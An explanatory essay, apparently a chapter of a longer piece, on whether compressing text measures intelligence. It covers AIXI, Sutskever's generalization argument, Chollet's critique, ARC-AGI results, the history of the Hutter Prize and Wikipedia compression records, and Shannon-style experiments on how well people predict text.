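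Mahoney's experiments in 1999 give some evidence that, among imperfect compressors, the better ones make more use of spelling, grammar and meaning. He ran seven programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, then scrambled the text by swapping letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. Scrambling increased the size of the better compressors' output more. The best compressor still needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice* and failed to answer a question about roses.

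Mahoney argues that people, though intelligent, can't compress text because they can't assign exact probabilities and repeat them for the decoder, which is easy for a computer. They can do the hard part, which is to recognize that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod". Mahoney's practical target was to predict text as well as people do, which language models later achieved.

### Hutter: prediction plus planning

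Passing for human in conversation is a narrow idea of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter condensed some 70 published definitions into a single one, on which intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also made it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent π's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments, and simple ones count the most.

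AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that gets the highest possible score. It extends Solomonoff induction from predicting a string to acting in a world. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The programs in the vote now take the agent's actions as input and output observations and rewards. AIXI keeps those that reproduce everything it has experienced so far, and gives a program of l bits the weight 2^−l. It then compares policies, which are rules for choosing each action from what has happened up to that point, by

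value(π) = Σ 2^−l(q) R(q, π)

where R(q, π) is the future reward that program q would pay to an agent with policy π, up to some time limit. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value.

For example, suppose the agent can press one of two buttons, once, and only two programs fit its experience. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 10. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for pressing left and 2 for pressing right, so AIXI presses right. If the right button gave only 3 in the 12-bit program, the weights would be the same, but the expected reward for pressing right would fall to 0.6 and AIXI would press left.

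Mahoney summarizes Hutter's result as a proof that an agent should assume that the shortest program consistent with its experience controls the environment. This summary is only roughly right, since AIXI presses the right button because of what a longer program predicts. The summary also leaves out rewards and planning. On the Human Knowledge Compression Contest pages, Hutter names compression and utility maximization as the two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, and says that other aspects, such as creativity and language, emerge from them. A compressor alone has no goals and takes no actions, so Legg and Hutter's formula gives it no score.

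The argument assumes that intelligence is success at collecting rewards, that simple environments matter most, and that AIXI has unlimited computing time. Hutter's restricted version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, and needs on the order of t × 2^l steps for each decision. At l = 100, about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is already more than 10^30.

A bad choice of universal machine also does more harm here than in prediction. A predictor with a bad prior still sees the data and can recover. An agent that starts out nearly certain that pressing a button will ruin it never presses the button, so it never learns that it was wrong. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that some universal machines make AIXI behave like this.

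AIXI shows that ideal prediction combined with planning is enough for the highest score. But lesser agents may do well without predicting much of what they observe; a chess program, for example, doesn't need to predict the colour of the board.

### Sutskever: what two datasets share

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked in an August 2023 talk, "An Observation on Generalization", why training on one kind of data helps with a different task. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answers. A theorem guarantees that if it fits many more examples than it has adjustable settings, it will do nearly as well on new examples from the same source. The reason, as in Solomonoff's theory, is that there are too few simple hypotheses for one to fit by accident. In unsupervised learning, the data come without answers. The program minimizes one quantity,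 such as log loss on raw text, while its developers hope that it will improve at something else, such as telling favourable reviews from hostile ones. Sutskever knew of no comparable guarantee that this would work.

His explanation involves compressing two datasets, X and Y, together. Their joint Kolmogorov complexity is

K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y | X)

up to a small term that grows with the logarithm of the complexities. K(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X. If X and Y have nothing in common, X doesn't help, and K(Y | X) is about the same as K(Y). If Y is a French translation of X, it is far smaller. The difference between K(Y) and K(Y | X) measures what the two datasets share.

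Let X be a large collection of raw text, and let Y be examples of the task we care about. A compressor that reaches K(X, Y) has used everything in X that helps with Y. Sutskever described this as low regret, meaning that the compressor's user need not worry that someone else could have got more out of X. He regarded training a neural network as a search through programs, and larger networks as better approximations to the ideal compressor. If he is right, next-token training on a large part of the internet would prepare a model for any task that shares structure with that text, even if nobody had the task in mind during training.

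Ordinary compressors use shared structure a little. In Mahoney's 1999 tests, the program that gained most from seeing more text compressed Hardy's whole novel to about 95% of the combined size of its two halves compressed separately.

The argument assumes that the raw text and the task share structure and that the compressor we have can find it. The pseudorandom texts in Mazor and colleagues' proof show that the second assumption can fail. The generator's output almost determines its seed, so an ideal compressor that has seen the output needs hardly any bits to encode the seed, but a computationally efficient compressor that reads the output first saves no bits on the seed.

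Another difficulty arises when X is much larger than Y. Suppose X takes 10^12 bits when ideally compressed, and Y alone takes a million. A compressor could come within one part in a million of the ideal for both together without learning anything from X that helps with Y. Like Mahoney's argument, Sutskever's gives a guarantee only for compressors very close to the ideal. Experiments are needed to show how much of what real models learn on one task transfers to another.

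In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported an encouraging result of this kind from OpenAI in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read text one step at a time and carried forward a summary made up of 4,096 numbers, called units. After a month of training, it reached 1.12 bits per byte. The researchers then stopped training it, had it read sentences from film reviews, and fitted a simple classifier that used a weighted sum of the units to label each sentence as positive or negative.

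The classifier was right on 91.8% of the sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test on which the best earlier result was 90.2%. It matched earlier systems with far fewer labelled examples. Most of the information was in a single unit, which the researchers called the sentiment neuron. On a larger set of film reviews from the website IMDb, a threshold on that unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

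The network's next-character training used no sentiment labels. But knowing the reviewer's opinion makes the next characters easier to predict, so the training favoured keeping track of it. This was a fairly easy case, because few facts about a product review help as much with predicting the rest of it, and the network's advantage was smaller on other kinds of text. Still, the experiment showed that the training could produce a usable concept that no one had specified. Sutskever later cited it as early support for the view that predicting text well leads to understanding it.

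In the 2023 talk, Sutskever also cited a 2020 OpenAI experiment with images. A network trained to predict the next pixel gave a simple classifier enough information to sort small photographs into ten categories with 96.3% accuracy. He acknowledged that his theory doesn't explain why a simple classifier is enough. A short code for X and Y can contain the useful information in a form that is hard to extract.

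### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a fixed task does not demonstrate intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too, whereas a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Compressing English text is a fixed task, so the objection applies to it as well.

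Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, the measure is

average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet's definition uses quantities from the same theory as Kolmogorov complexity. Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest program that handles the training situations helps little in writing one that handles the later situations. For example, the shortest program for driving on the dry roads of a training course may contain nothing about snow. Compression can help a system extract what its experience contains, but under this definition it is at most a tool, because the system must also handle situations its experience doesn't cover.

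The objection is strongest against a compressor that comes with trained weights or a large dictionary, because its developers have supplied it with prior knowledge. It is weaker against an online code, whose length includes the predictor's losses while it is still learning. Suppose two predictors start at 2 bits per character and improve at a steady rate to 1, but one needs a million characters and the other ten million. Once both have reached 1 bit per character, the slower learner's compressed file is 4.5 million bits longer. The length of an online code therefore measures how efficiently a predictor learns, although only on the data in the file. Compression contests still don't meet Chollet's definition, which requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers anticipated, because entrants know the file in advance.

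Chollet's definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

### Compression on Chollet's own puzzles

In the same paper, Chollet proposed a benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and uses it to complete another pair. A rule might be to shrink a large shape and give it the colour of some scattered dots. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorized answers don't help, and most people can solve most of the puzzles. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

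These puzzles suit a test of compression because they provide little data. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applied minimum description length to them. It described grids as arrangements of simple one-coloured shapes and looked for the description with the smallest total length. Its models were too simple to cover many of the puzzles.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, went further with CompressARC, a neural network with only 76,000 weights. It treats a puzzle as a file with a part missing. It aims to find the shortest program that outputs all the known grids and can fill the empty one with anything. If the shortest program for the known grids contains the puzzle's rule, it should fill the empty grid correctly.

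Since nobody can search all programs, Liao and Gu limit the search to programs of a single form. The program generates some random noise, and the network turns the noise into probabilities for the colour of each cell. The program also needs enough extra bits to make the known cells come out right. Training minimizes

bits needed to specify the noise + log loss on the known cells

The network starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. After 2,000 training steps, which took about 20 minutes per puzzle, it solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles, with two guesses allowed.

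In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to their position in the grid. After about 350 steps, CompressARC was colouring the boxes correctly. Liao and Gu then looked at how it stored the solution. Of the 18 groups of numbers that could carry information, 14 had fallen to zero. The other four held the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

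The design of the network contributes a lot to the score, so the score doesn't show what compression can do on its own. Liao and Gu built in the assumption that rotating a puzzle's grids or swapping its colours doesn't make it a different puzzle, and added operations suited to grids, such as shifting by one cell. They used the benchmark's training puzzles to guide these choices. A standard image network trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%, but it lacked both the special design and the compression objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

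The quantity that CompressARC minimizes also leaves out the weights. The largest grids have 900 cells, so eight of them take about 24,000 bits uncompressed. Even at one bit each, the weights would take three times as much, so a two-part code that included them would be longer than the puzzle itself.

AlexNot uses no neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), describe it as an evolutionary search for the programs that best compress a puzzle. It repeatedly modifies candidate programs, using hand-written pattern-matchers to find promising changes, and keeps the better ones. Keeping many candidates gives a rough version of Solomonoff's weighted vote, and a person can read every program it finds. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each.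 CompressARC scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark. Case and Danger don't attribute AlexNot's results to compression alone, and they title one section "Compression Is Not All You Need".

Learning from many puzzles at once helps. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch on ARC-AGI-1's training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44%, more than twice CompressARC's score. We would expect this from Sutskever's argument if puzzles with different rules share concepts, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

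Systems that start from a large language model do far better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models from November 2026 that scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation's 2026 contest limits computing power and allows no internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the contest passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that the winner reached 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24%.

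| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The puzzle being solved | 20% | about 4% |
| AlexNot | The puzzle being solved, with hand-written pattern-matchers | | 13.33% |
| Vakde's transformer | The benchmark's puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Large-scale pretraining and further training | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Among models trained from scratch, the best one Faisal mentions has 76 million weights and scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

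The high scores also don't test compression alone, because developers train these models further after next-token training, often by reinforcement learning, and the models can reason at length before they answer. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which copies of an openly available language model write and test programs for the hidden rule, and another step revises the results. The entry reached 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Like AlexNot, it searches for programs, but a pretrained model proposes them. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design and training choices.

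How well the puzzles measure intelligence is also debatable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition, because it measures how many actions a system needs to master an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its notes. The model turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them, so finding a short description seems to have been part of how it learned.

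These counts include only the actions within a game. Chollet's definition also divides by earlier experience, and Astra's developers trained it on more text than any person could read. CompressARC solves a fifth of the original puzzles, training only on the puzzle it is solving. To compare how efficiently the two learn, we would need a common scale for Astra's training text and the knowledge of grids that Liao and Gu built into CompressARC.

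## What did twenty years of compressing Wikipedia show?

A compression contest can use one scale, bytes, to measure both the knowledge developers build into a program and the knowledge the program learns itself. Two long-running contests do this with the same text. Hutter's prize, launched in 2006, was originally for compressing enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from March of that year. In 2020 he increased both the prize and the text tenfold, to a nominal €500,000 and the first billion bytes, a file called enwik9. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* also ranks programs by how small they make enwik9, but offers no money and sets no limits on time or memory. About three quarters of enwik9 is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and formatting codes.

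### Why memorizing the file doesn't help

The Hutter Prize's score is the size of the compressor plus the size of a self-extracting archive, a program that contains the decompressor and outputs the whole file with no other input. An entry wins if its total is at least 1% below the record, and the award is €500,000 times the percentage reduction. Each program may use up to 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours on one core of the organizers' test machines, but no graphics processor (GPU). Winners must publish their source code.

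A program that contained all of enwik9 could output it from an empty archive, but the program would be a gigabyte long. Storing less knowledge still adds to the program's size, as in any two-part code. Because the prize also counts the compressor, a list of common English words that both programs need adds two or three times its length to the total. Without this rule, an entrant could spend months of computing on the archive, hide the result inside the "compressor", and have it copy the archive out.

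Machine learning researchers usually guard against memorization by testing a program on text it hasn't seen. The Hutter Prize organizers argue in their FAQ that nobody can be sure the text is unseen, since a large network may have trained on the whole internet, including copies of the test text. Every entrant for the prize has seen the file they must compress, but this doesn't matter under the prize's rules.

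In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) still suspects that recent entries overfit enwik9, and asks whether they learn syntax, meaning or "just formatting". The score includes the program's length, so fitting a program to chance patterns doesn't improve it, just as with Solomonoff's hypotheses. But entrants can still exploit real patterns that are of no wider interest, and the prize accepts programs that fail on every other file. The 2024 winner, *fx2-cmix*, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, rearranges Wikipedia's articles before compressing them, so that each comes after similar ones. Finding a good order takes some knowledge of the articles, but the order is no use for compressing any other text.

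### From repeated strings to mixed predictions

Gzip, with its references to repeated strings and a Huffman code, reduces enwik9 to 322.6 MB, or 2.58 bits per byte. In *tufazip*, Tommy He (2026) traces the next big improvement to PPM, a method John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced in 1984. PPM predicts the next character by counting which characters followed the last few earlier in the file. If "o" followed "compressi" all twenty times it appeared, PPM gives "o" a high probability. If the last few characters have never appeared together before, PPM uses fewer of them. An arithmetic coder then uses the probabilities to write the compressed file. One PPM program in Mahoney's table, ppmd, reduces enwik9 to 184.0 MB, or 1.47 bits per byte.

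The last few characters are only one possible basis for a prediction. In a table, the cell above may be a better guide, and in a sentence, the previous two words. Context mixing, the method behind Mahoney's PAQ programs, runs many small models at once, each looking at a different part of the preceding text, and combines their predictions. PAQ predicts one bit at a time, so each model only has to supply one number, the probability that the next bit is a 1. Recent versions combine these by what Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, calls logistic mixing:

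ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the probability from model i, wᵢ is the weight of that model, and p is the combined probability. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a 1.

Suppose there are two models, both with a weight of 1. One gives a probability of 0.99 and the other has no idea, so it gives 0.5. The combined probability is 0.99, because even odds have a logarithm of zero and drop out of the sum. A plain average would have been 0.745, and if the bit is a 1, that would raise the log loss from 0.01 bits to 0.42. If both models give 0.9, the combined probability is 0.988, as it should be if they rely on independent evidence. Often they don't, and the result is then overconfident, so the program has to learn suitable weights. After each bit it changes them by

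wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (y − p) ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

where y is the bit that occurred and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Models that leaned the right way gain weight, and the change is larger the further the combined prediction was from the truth. The decompressor makes the same changes, since it has just recovered the same bit.

This is next-token training on a very small scale, with a bit as the token and a single layer of weights. Solomonoff's weighted average of probabilities eventually puts nearly all the weight on the best model, if one is consistently better than the rest. But PAQ can keep combining models that are good at different things, and so predict better than any of them.

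All the prize's winners have built on PAQ. Knoll's cmix also builds on it. It combines more than 2,000 models (*Nacrith*, 2026) and adds an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network. The version in Mahoney's table reaches 108.2 MB, but it needs 31 GB of memory and about a week. Since 2021, the winners have largely been versions of cmix that fit within the prize's limits.

### Sending a network without its weights

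In 2019 the programmer Fabrice Bellard replaced the hand-built models with a single neural network in his program nncp. By 2021 the program's largest network had 187 million weights, which at 16 bits each would fill 374 MB, more than three times the size of the compressed file. The compressed file contains none of these weights, because nncp uses an online code.

The encoder and the decoder start with identical untrained networks. After encoding each symbol, the encoder makes a small training adjustment to its network's weights. The decoder's network gives the same probabilities, so the decoder can recover the symbol and make the same adjustment. When the file ends, the decoder has rebuilt the trained network as a by-product. The length of the archive is

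Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the symbol at position t and θₜ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on everything before it.

This sum includes the extra bits used while the network is learning, but not the number of weights. Nncp uses about 16,000 symbols, most of them parts of words, so an untrained network that gives them all equal probability needs 14 bits for each. A network that would predict better after training can therefore compress worse than one that learns faster. *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (Bellard, 2019) reports such a case. Transformers already beat LSTMs on ordinary language-modelling tests, which score a network after training, but Bellard's LSTM learned faster and compressed enwik9 to 128.3 MB, compared with 130.4 MB for the transformer. Cmix did much better than both, at 116.4 MB.

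The decoder can also train again on text it has already recovered. *NNCP v2* (Bellard, 2021) used this to make up for the transformer's slow learning. After every 500,000 symbols, the program retrained on the previous 10 million, so most symbols came up about 20 times. This retraining and a larger transformer reduced enwik9 to 112.2 MB, compared with 115.7 MB for the version of cmix available then. On enwik8, which is a tenth as long, cmix still compressed slightly better. This fits the idea that the network needed more text to make up for the extra bits it used while learning. Bellard reports that by October 2023 nncp had reduced enwik9 to 107.3 MB, including the program itself.

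Rounding errors cause even more trouble here than with a fixed network, because a tiny difference in one training step affects all later predictions. For the first version, Bellard wrote an arithmetic library that gives the same results on every processor. With the 2021 version, decoding is guaranteed only on the same hardware and software that encoded the file.

Tommy He's tufazip, published in October 2026 by the company Tufa Labs, adds a small two-part code to the online code. Its transformer has 163 million weights in twelve layers and learns as it compresses. The archive includes a smaller network, trained in advance and then cut down to 4.33 MB, or about one bit for each of its 34 million weights. The program copies that network's two trained layers to fill the transformer's twelve, and each layer then learns separately. Storing the smaller network adds 0.035 bits per byte, so training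 it in advance helps only if it saves more than that. The total is 105.4 MB, or 0.843 bits per byte. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that compressing the file takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs, and so does decompressing it.

Entrants to the prize now use the same idea within tighter limits. *cmix-obias*, which descends from fx2-cmix through cmix-lex, contains 23,002 bytes of weights trained in advance. Its developer also made the program 76% faster and used the time saved to run a larger LSTM.

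### The records

The sizes below include the decompressor and come from Mahoney, Tommy He and the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The prize's records for enwik9 also include the compressor.

| Date | Program | File | Total size (MB) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f (baseline for the prize) | enwik8 | 18.32 | 1.466 |
| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | enwik8 | 17.07 | 1.366 |
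| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | enwik8 | 16.48 | 1.319 |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | enwik8 | 15.95 | 1.276 |
| November 2017 | phda9 | enwik8 | 15.28 | 1.223 |
| July 2019 | phda9 (baseline for the larger prize) | enwik9 | 116.67 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | starlit | enwik9 | 115.35 | 0.923 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | enwik9 | 114.16 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | enwik9 | 112.58 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | enwik9 | 110.79 | 0.886 |
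| October 2023 | nncp (outside the prize's limits) | enwik9 | 107.26 | 0.858 |
| October 2026 | tufazip (outside the prize's limits) | enwik9 | 105.39 | 0.843 |

The drop from 1.22 to 0.93 bits per byte between 2017 and 2019 came from the switch from enwik8 to the longer enwik9, since versions of phda9 produced both figures. A longer file gives a program more to learn from, and the extra text in enwik9 may also be more repetitive. Progress within each file was slow. The enwik8 record fell by 17% in eleven years, and the enwik9 record by 5% in the next five. Hutter had expected an improvement of at most about 1% a year. The eight awards totaled less than €38,000.

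Tufazip was second in Mahoney's ranking when Tommy He submitted it on 7 September 2026. By 21 November, Downing reports, a dozen programs could beat it, all of them hybrids that don't rely on a neural network alone. The organizers had predicted in the FAQ that major progress would come from programs that learn the rules of language from the text, rather than from people writing thousands of rules. Nncp largely supports this prediction. Its single network, with no grammar and no built-in list of English words, overtook cmix, which has more than 2,000 models and had many years' head start. But the success of the hybrids means that hand-built models still capture something that these networks miss, or learn too slowly to use.

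Lifting the limits on hardware made surprisingly little difference. If we leave out the size of the compressor, as Mahoney does, fx2-cmix's total is 110.4 MB. Tufazip's is only 4.5% smaller, though it uses vastly more computation. More computation seems to help little when there is only a gigabyte of text to learn from.

### Did the prize matter?

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks the prize is sound in theory but has become irrelevant in practice. Branwen's *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) finds almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, and suggests that the most lasting contribution may be enwik8 and enwik9, which other researchers use as convenient test files. The contest's history supports this. Nncp's transformer follows a published design, Transformer-XL, and LSTMs also came from outside the contest, so compression took its main neural-network ideas from other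 research.

Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, points out that the prize's winners were already predicting the next token in 2006, long before this became fashionable. They were early, but Shannon did it by hand in 1948, and speech-recognition researchers had been building language models for decades. Being early is also weak evidence that the winners influenced later work.

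Branwen's explanation is that the charge for size keeps out the large models with which AI improved. Suppose that one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the larger model breaks even after

8 × 10¹² / 0.01 = 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes

which is 800 TB of text. Enwik9 is 800,000 times shorter. On a file of that length, even a saving of 0.1 bits per byte pays for only 12.5 MB of extra model. Any program larger than the current record of 110.8 MB would lose even with an empty archive. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which would take up 22 GB at a single bit each.

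The organizers say in the FAQ that a large network can compete if it learns online, since its trained weights then don't count toward the measured size. nncp and tufazip show that this is correct. The size rule excludes only networks trained beforehand. A large network that learns from scratch is still restricted by the computing limit and the length of the file. The length of the file may matter more, because Mahoney's benchmark doesn't limit computing, yet tufazip has only about a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3. The organizers name larger collections of text as the alternative to online learning.

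The Hutter Prize's organisers say they limit computing partly to keep the contest fair. The first winner, Alexander Rhatushnyak, had no suitable computer and regularly cycled 8 km to a friend's to test his programs. The organisers also want to reward ideas rather than spending. Anyone with unlimited computing could find the shortest archive by trying all programs, and would learn nothing useful from it. They exclude GPUs because GPUs suit methods that do the same operation on many numbers at once, which puts other promising ideas at a disadvantage. They hope that an algorithm developed under these limits would excel at AI tasks with a thousand times the resources.

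This hope is the weakest part of the defence. The methods that work best with little data and computing may not be the ones that gain most from more. In Bellard's 2019 experiments, the LSTM beat the transformer on both files, so a contest with similarly limited data and computing would have favoured the LSTM. But the transformer had caught up by the end of enwik9, and language models trained with far more text and computing have almost all been transformers. The prize may therefore have led its entrants away from the approach that scaled best.

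Other supporters of the prize think the field went wrong, rather than the contest. In *The Science of Algorithmic Bias vs the Industry of "Algorithmic Bias"*, James Bowery (2022) calls large language models "the antithesis of The Hutter Prize" because their developers boast of their size. Bowery takes Solomonoff's proof to mean that the best predictions come from the fewest parameters that can describe the data, and thinks boasting of size contradicts it.

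Bowery wants researchers to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, and argues that this would also expose biased sources. Suppose that 4,096 reports give the boiling point of water as 99°C and 512 give it as 100°C. Taken alone, these reports take fewer bits to describe if we treat the smaller group as off by one degree. But if air pressure measurements showed that most of the laboratories were at sea level, treating the larger group as wrong could give a shorter total description, because a boiling point of 100°C would make many other observations easier to describe. A model can imitate what people write without determining which group is right.

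But the objection misstates Solomonoff's result. His theory measures the length of a program, not its number of parameters, and the two can differ greatly. For example, tufazip's 163 million weights are produced from a 4.33 MB file and the text itself. A large model conflicts with the theory only if its description is longer than the savings it brings, and for a model trained on far more than a gigabyte, those savings have to be calculated on its training text. Bowery makes a stronger point in complaining that developers report how well their models predict but leave out the length of the description.

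Branwen proposes to stop counting the program's size and instead test the program on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants could train on anything available today, including all of Wikipedia, and then submit a frozen program. The organizers would run it on a fixed amount of hardware, including GPUs, to predict the changes to Wikipedia over the following month or year. No one could memorize the answers. The task would also require more knowledge of the world than enwik9 does, because a good forecast depends on which facts will go out of date and which topics will grow.

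Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions, and score only for improving on them. If the champion gives the next word a probability of 1/4 and the entrant gives it 1/2, the entrant gains 1 bit. An entrant who copies the champion scores zero, however large the model. Nobody would have to repeat the computing that went into earlier winners.

The proposal would lose some advantages of the original contest. Anyone with a suitable machine can check a Hutter Prize entry years later on the same file and compare it with every earlier record. Scores on successive years of edits wouldn't be comparable, because some years are harder to predict than others. The new contest would also stop measuring how much knowledge entrants put into their programs beforehand. A model trained on the whole internet would get the same score as one that had learned as much from a single gigabyte.

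## How well do people predict text, and what happened when models overtook them?

The enwik9 records show how much programs improved, but not how they compare with people. To make that comparison, Mahoney used an experiment Shannon published in 1951, in which a person guesses a text letter by letter. Mahoney interpreted the result as an entropy of about 1 bit per character, and treated this as the level a program would have to reach to model language as well as people do.

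### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon starts from the idea that anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without being able to write them down. In his experiment, a subject sees the beginning of an unfamiliar passage, reduced to 26 letters and the space, and guesses the next character until the guess is right. The experimenter records the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject needed one guess for 79 of them, two for 8, and more than five for only 8.

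The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. Suppose the subject had a twin who always made the same guesses in the same order. On reading the number 3, the twin would know that their third guess was right, and could recover the whole text this way. The text and the list therefore have the same entropy, but the list is easier to analyse because so many of its entries are 1.

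Let qᵢ be the share of characters that took i guesses. Shannon proved that, for a subject who always guesses the likeliest remaining character, the entropy H satisfies

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where H is the average uncertainty about the next character given the preceding text that the subject has seen. The upper bound is the cost of encoding the guess numbers using only their overall frequencies. The true figure can be lower because the numbers don't show how sure the subject was.

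For example, suppose that 80% of characters take one guess and 20% take two. The subject may have been 80% sure every time, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or the subject may have been certain about 60% of the characters and undecided between two equally likely letters for the other 40%, getting half of those right on the first try. The entropy is then only 0.4 bits, although the guess numbers are the same. These two values are the formula's upper and lower bounds.

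Shannon's main experiment used 100 passages from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. The subject's first guess at the next letter was right 60% of the time when the preceding 14 letters were known, and 80% of the time in a similar test with 100 letters. With 100 letters, the bounds on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with Shannon's estimate of 2.3 bits based on structure up to eight letters back.

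The lower bound is the less certain of the two because its proof assumes ideal guessing, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that it still held. The sample was also very small. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), the only subject was Shannon's wife, who made 100 predictions for each length of context.

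Ren and colleagues repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They found that upper bounds based on samples of 100 predictions could range from about 1.1 to 1.5 bits and tended to be too low, because small samples miss rare surprises. They got an upper bound of about 1.4 bits from everyone's predictions, extrapolated to unlimited context. Their preferred estimate is 1.22 bits, which uses only the 1,000 best sessions. That figure may overstate how well people predict, since a session can go well because the sentence was easy or because the subject looked it up, which the researchers couldn't prevent.

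### Betting on the next letter

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King found a way to measure how sure people were. Their subjects gambled imaginary money on the next character. They divided all their capital among the 27 possibilities, lost whatever they had put on the wrong ones, and received 27 times what they had put on the right one. In the long run, the best strategy is to divide the money in proportion to the probabilities. If a subject starts with a capital of 1 and has S after n characters, the estimate of the entropy, which Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, sets out, is

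log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

A subject who always bets half their money on the right character multiplies their total by 13.5 each time. The estimate is then 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit, which is the log loss of a prediction of 1/2. The method therefore measures a person's log loss in the same way as a language model's.

In one experiment, 12 people bet on 75 characters from the same biography of Jefferson. Ren and colleagues report that individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Pooling the bets gave 1.25, the upper bound that Teahan and Cleary (1996) cite in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*. In a second experiment, two people bet on 220 characters of a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. The method takes a lot of patience, and most subjects gave up before finishing when Ren and colleagues tried a version of it online.

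Mahoney thinks these figures are too high, because people overestimate the chance of rare events, as the popularity of lotteries suggests. Suppose one character has a 99% chance of coming next, there is only one alternative, and the subject bets 90% of the money on the likely one. The average loss is then 0.18 bits, compared with 0.08 for someone who bets 99%. Many characters in English text are nearly certain, so such caution could add a good deal to the total.

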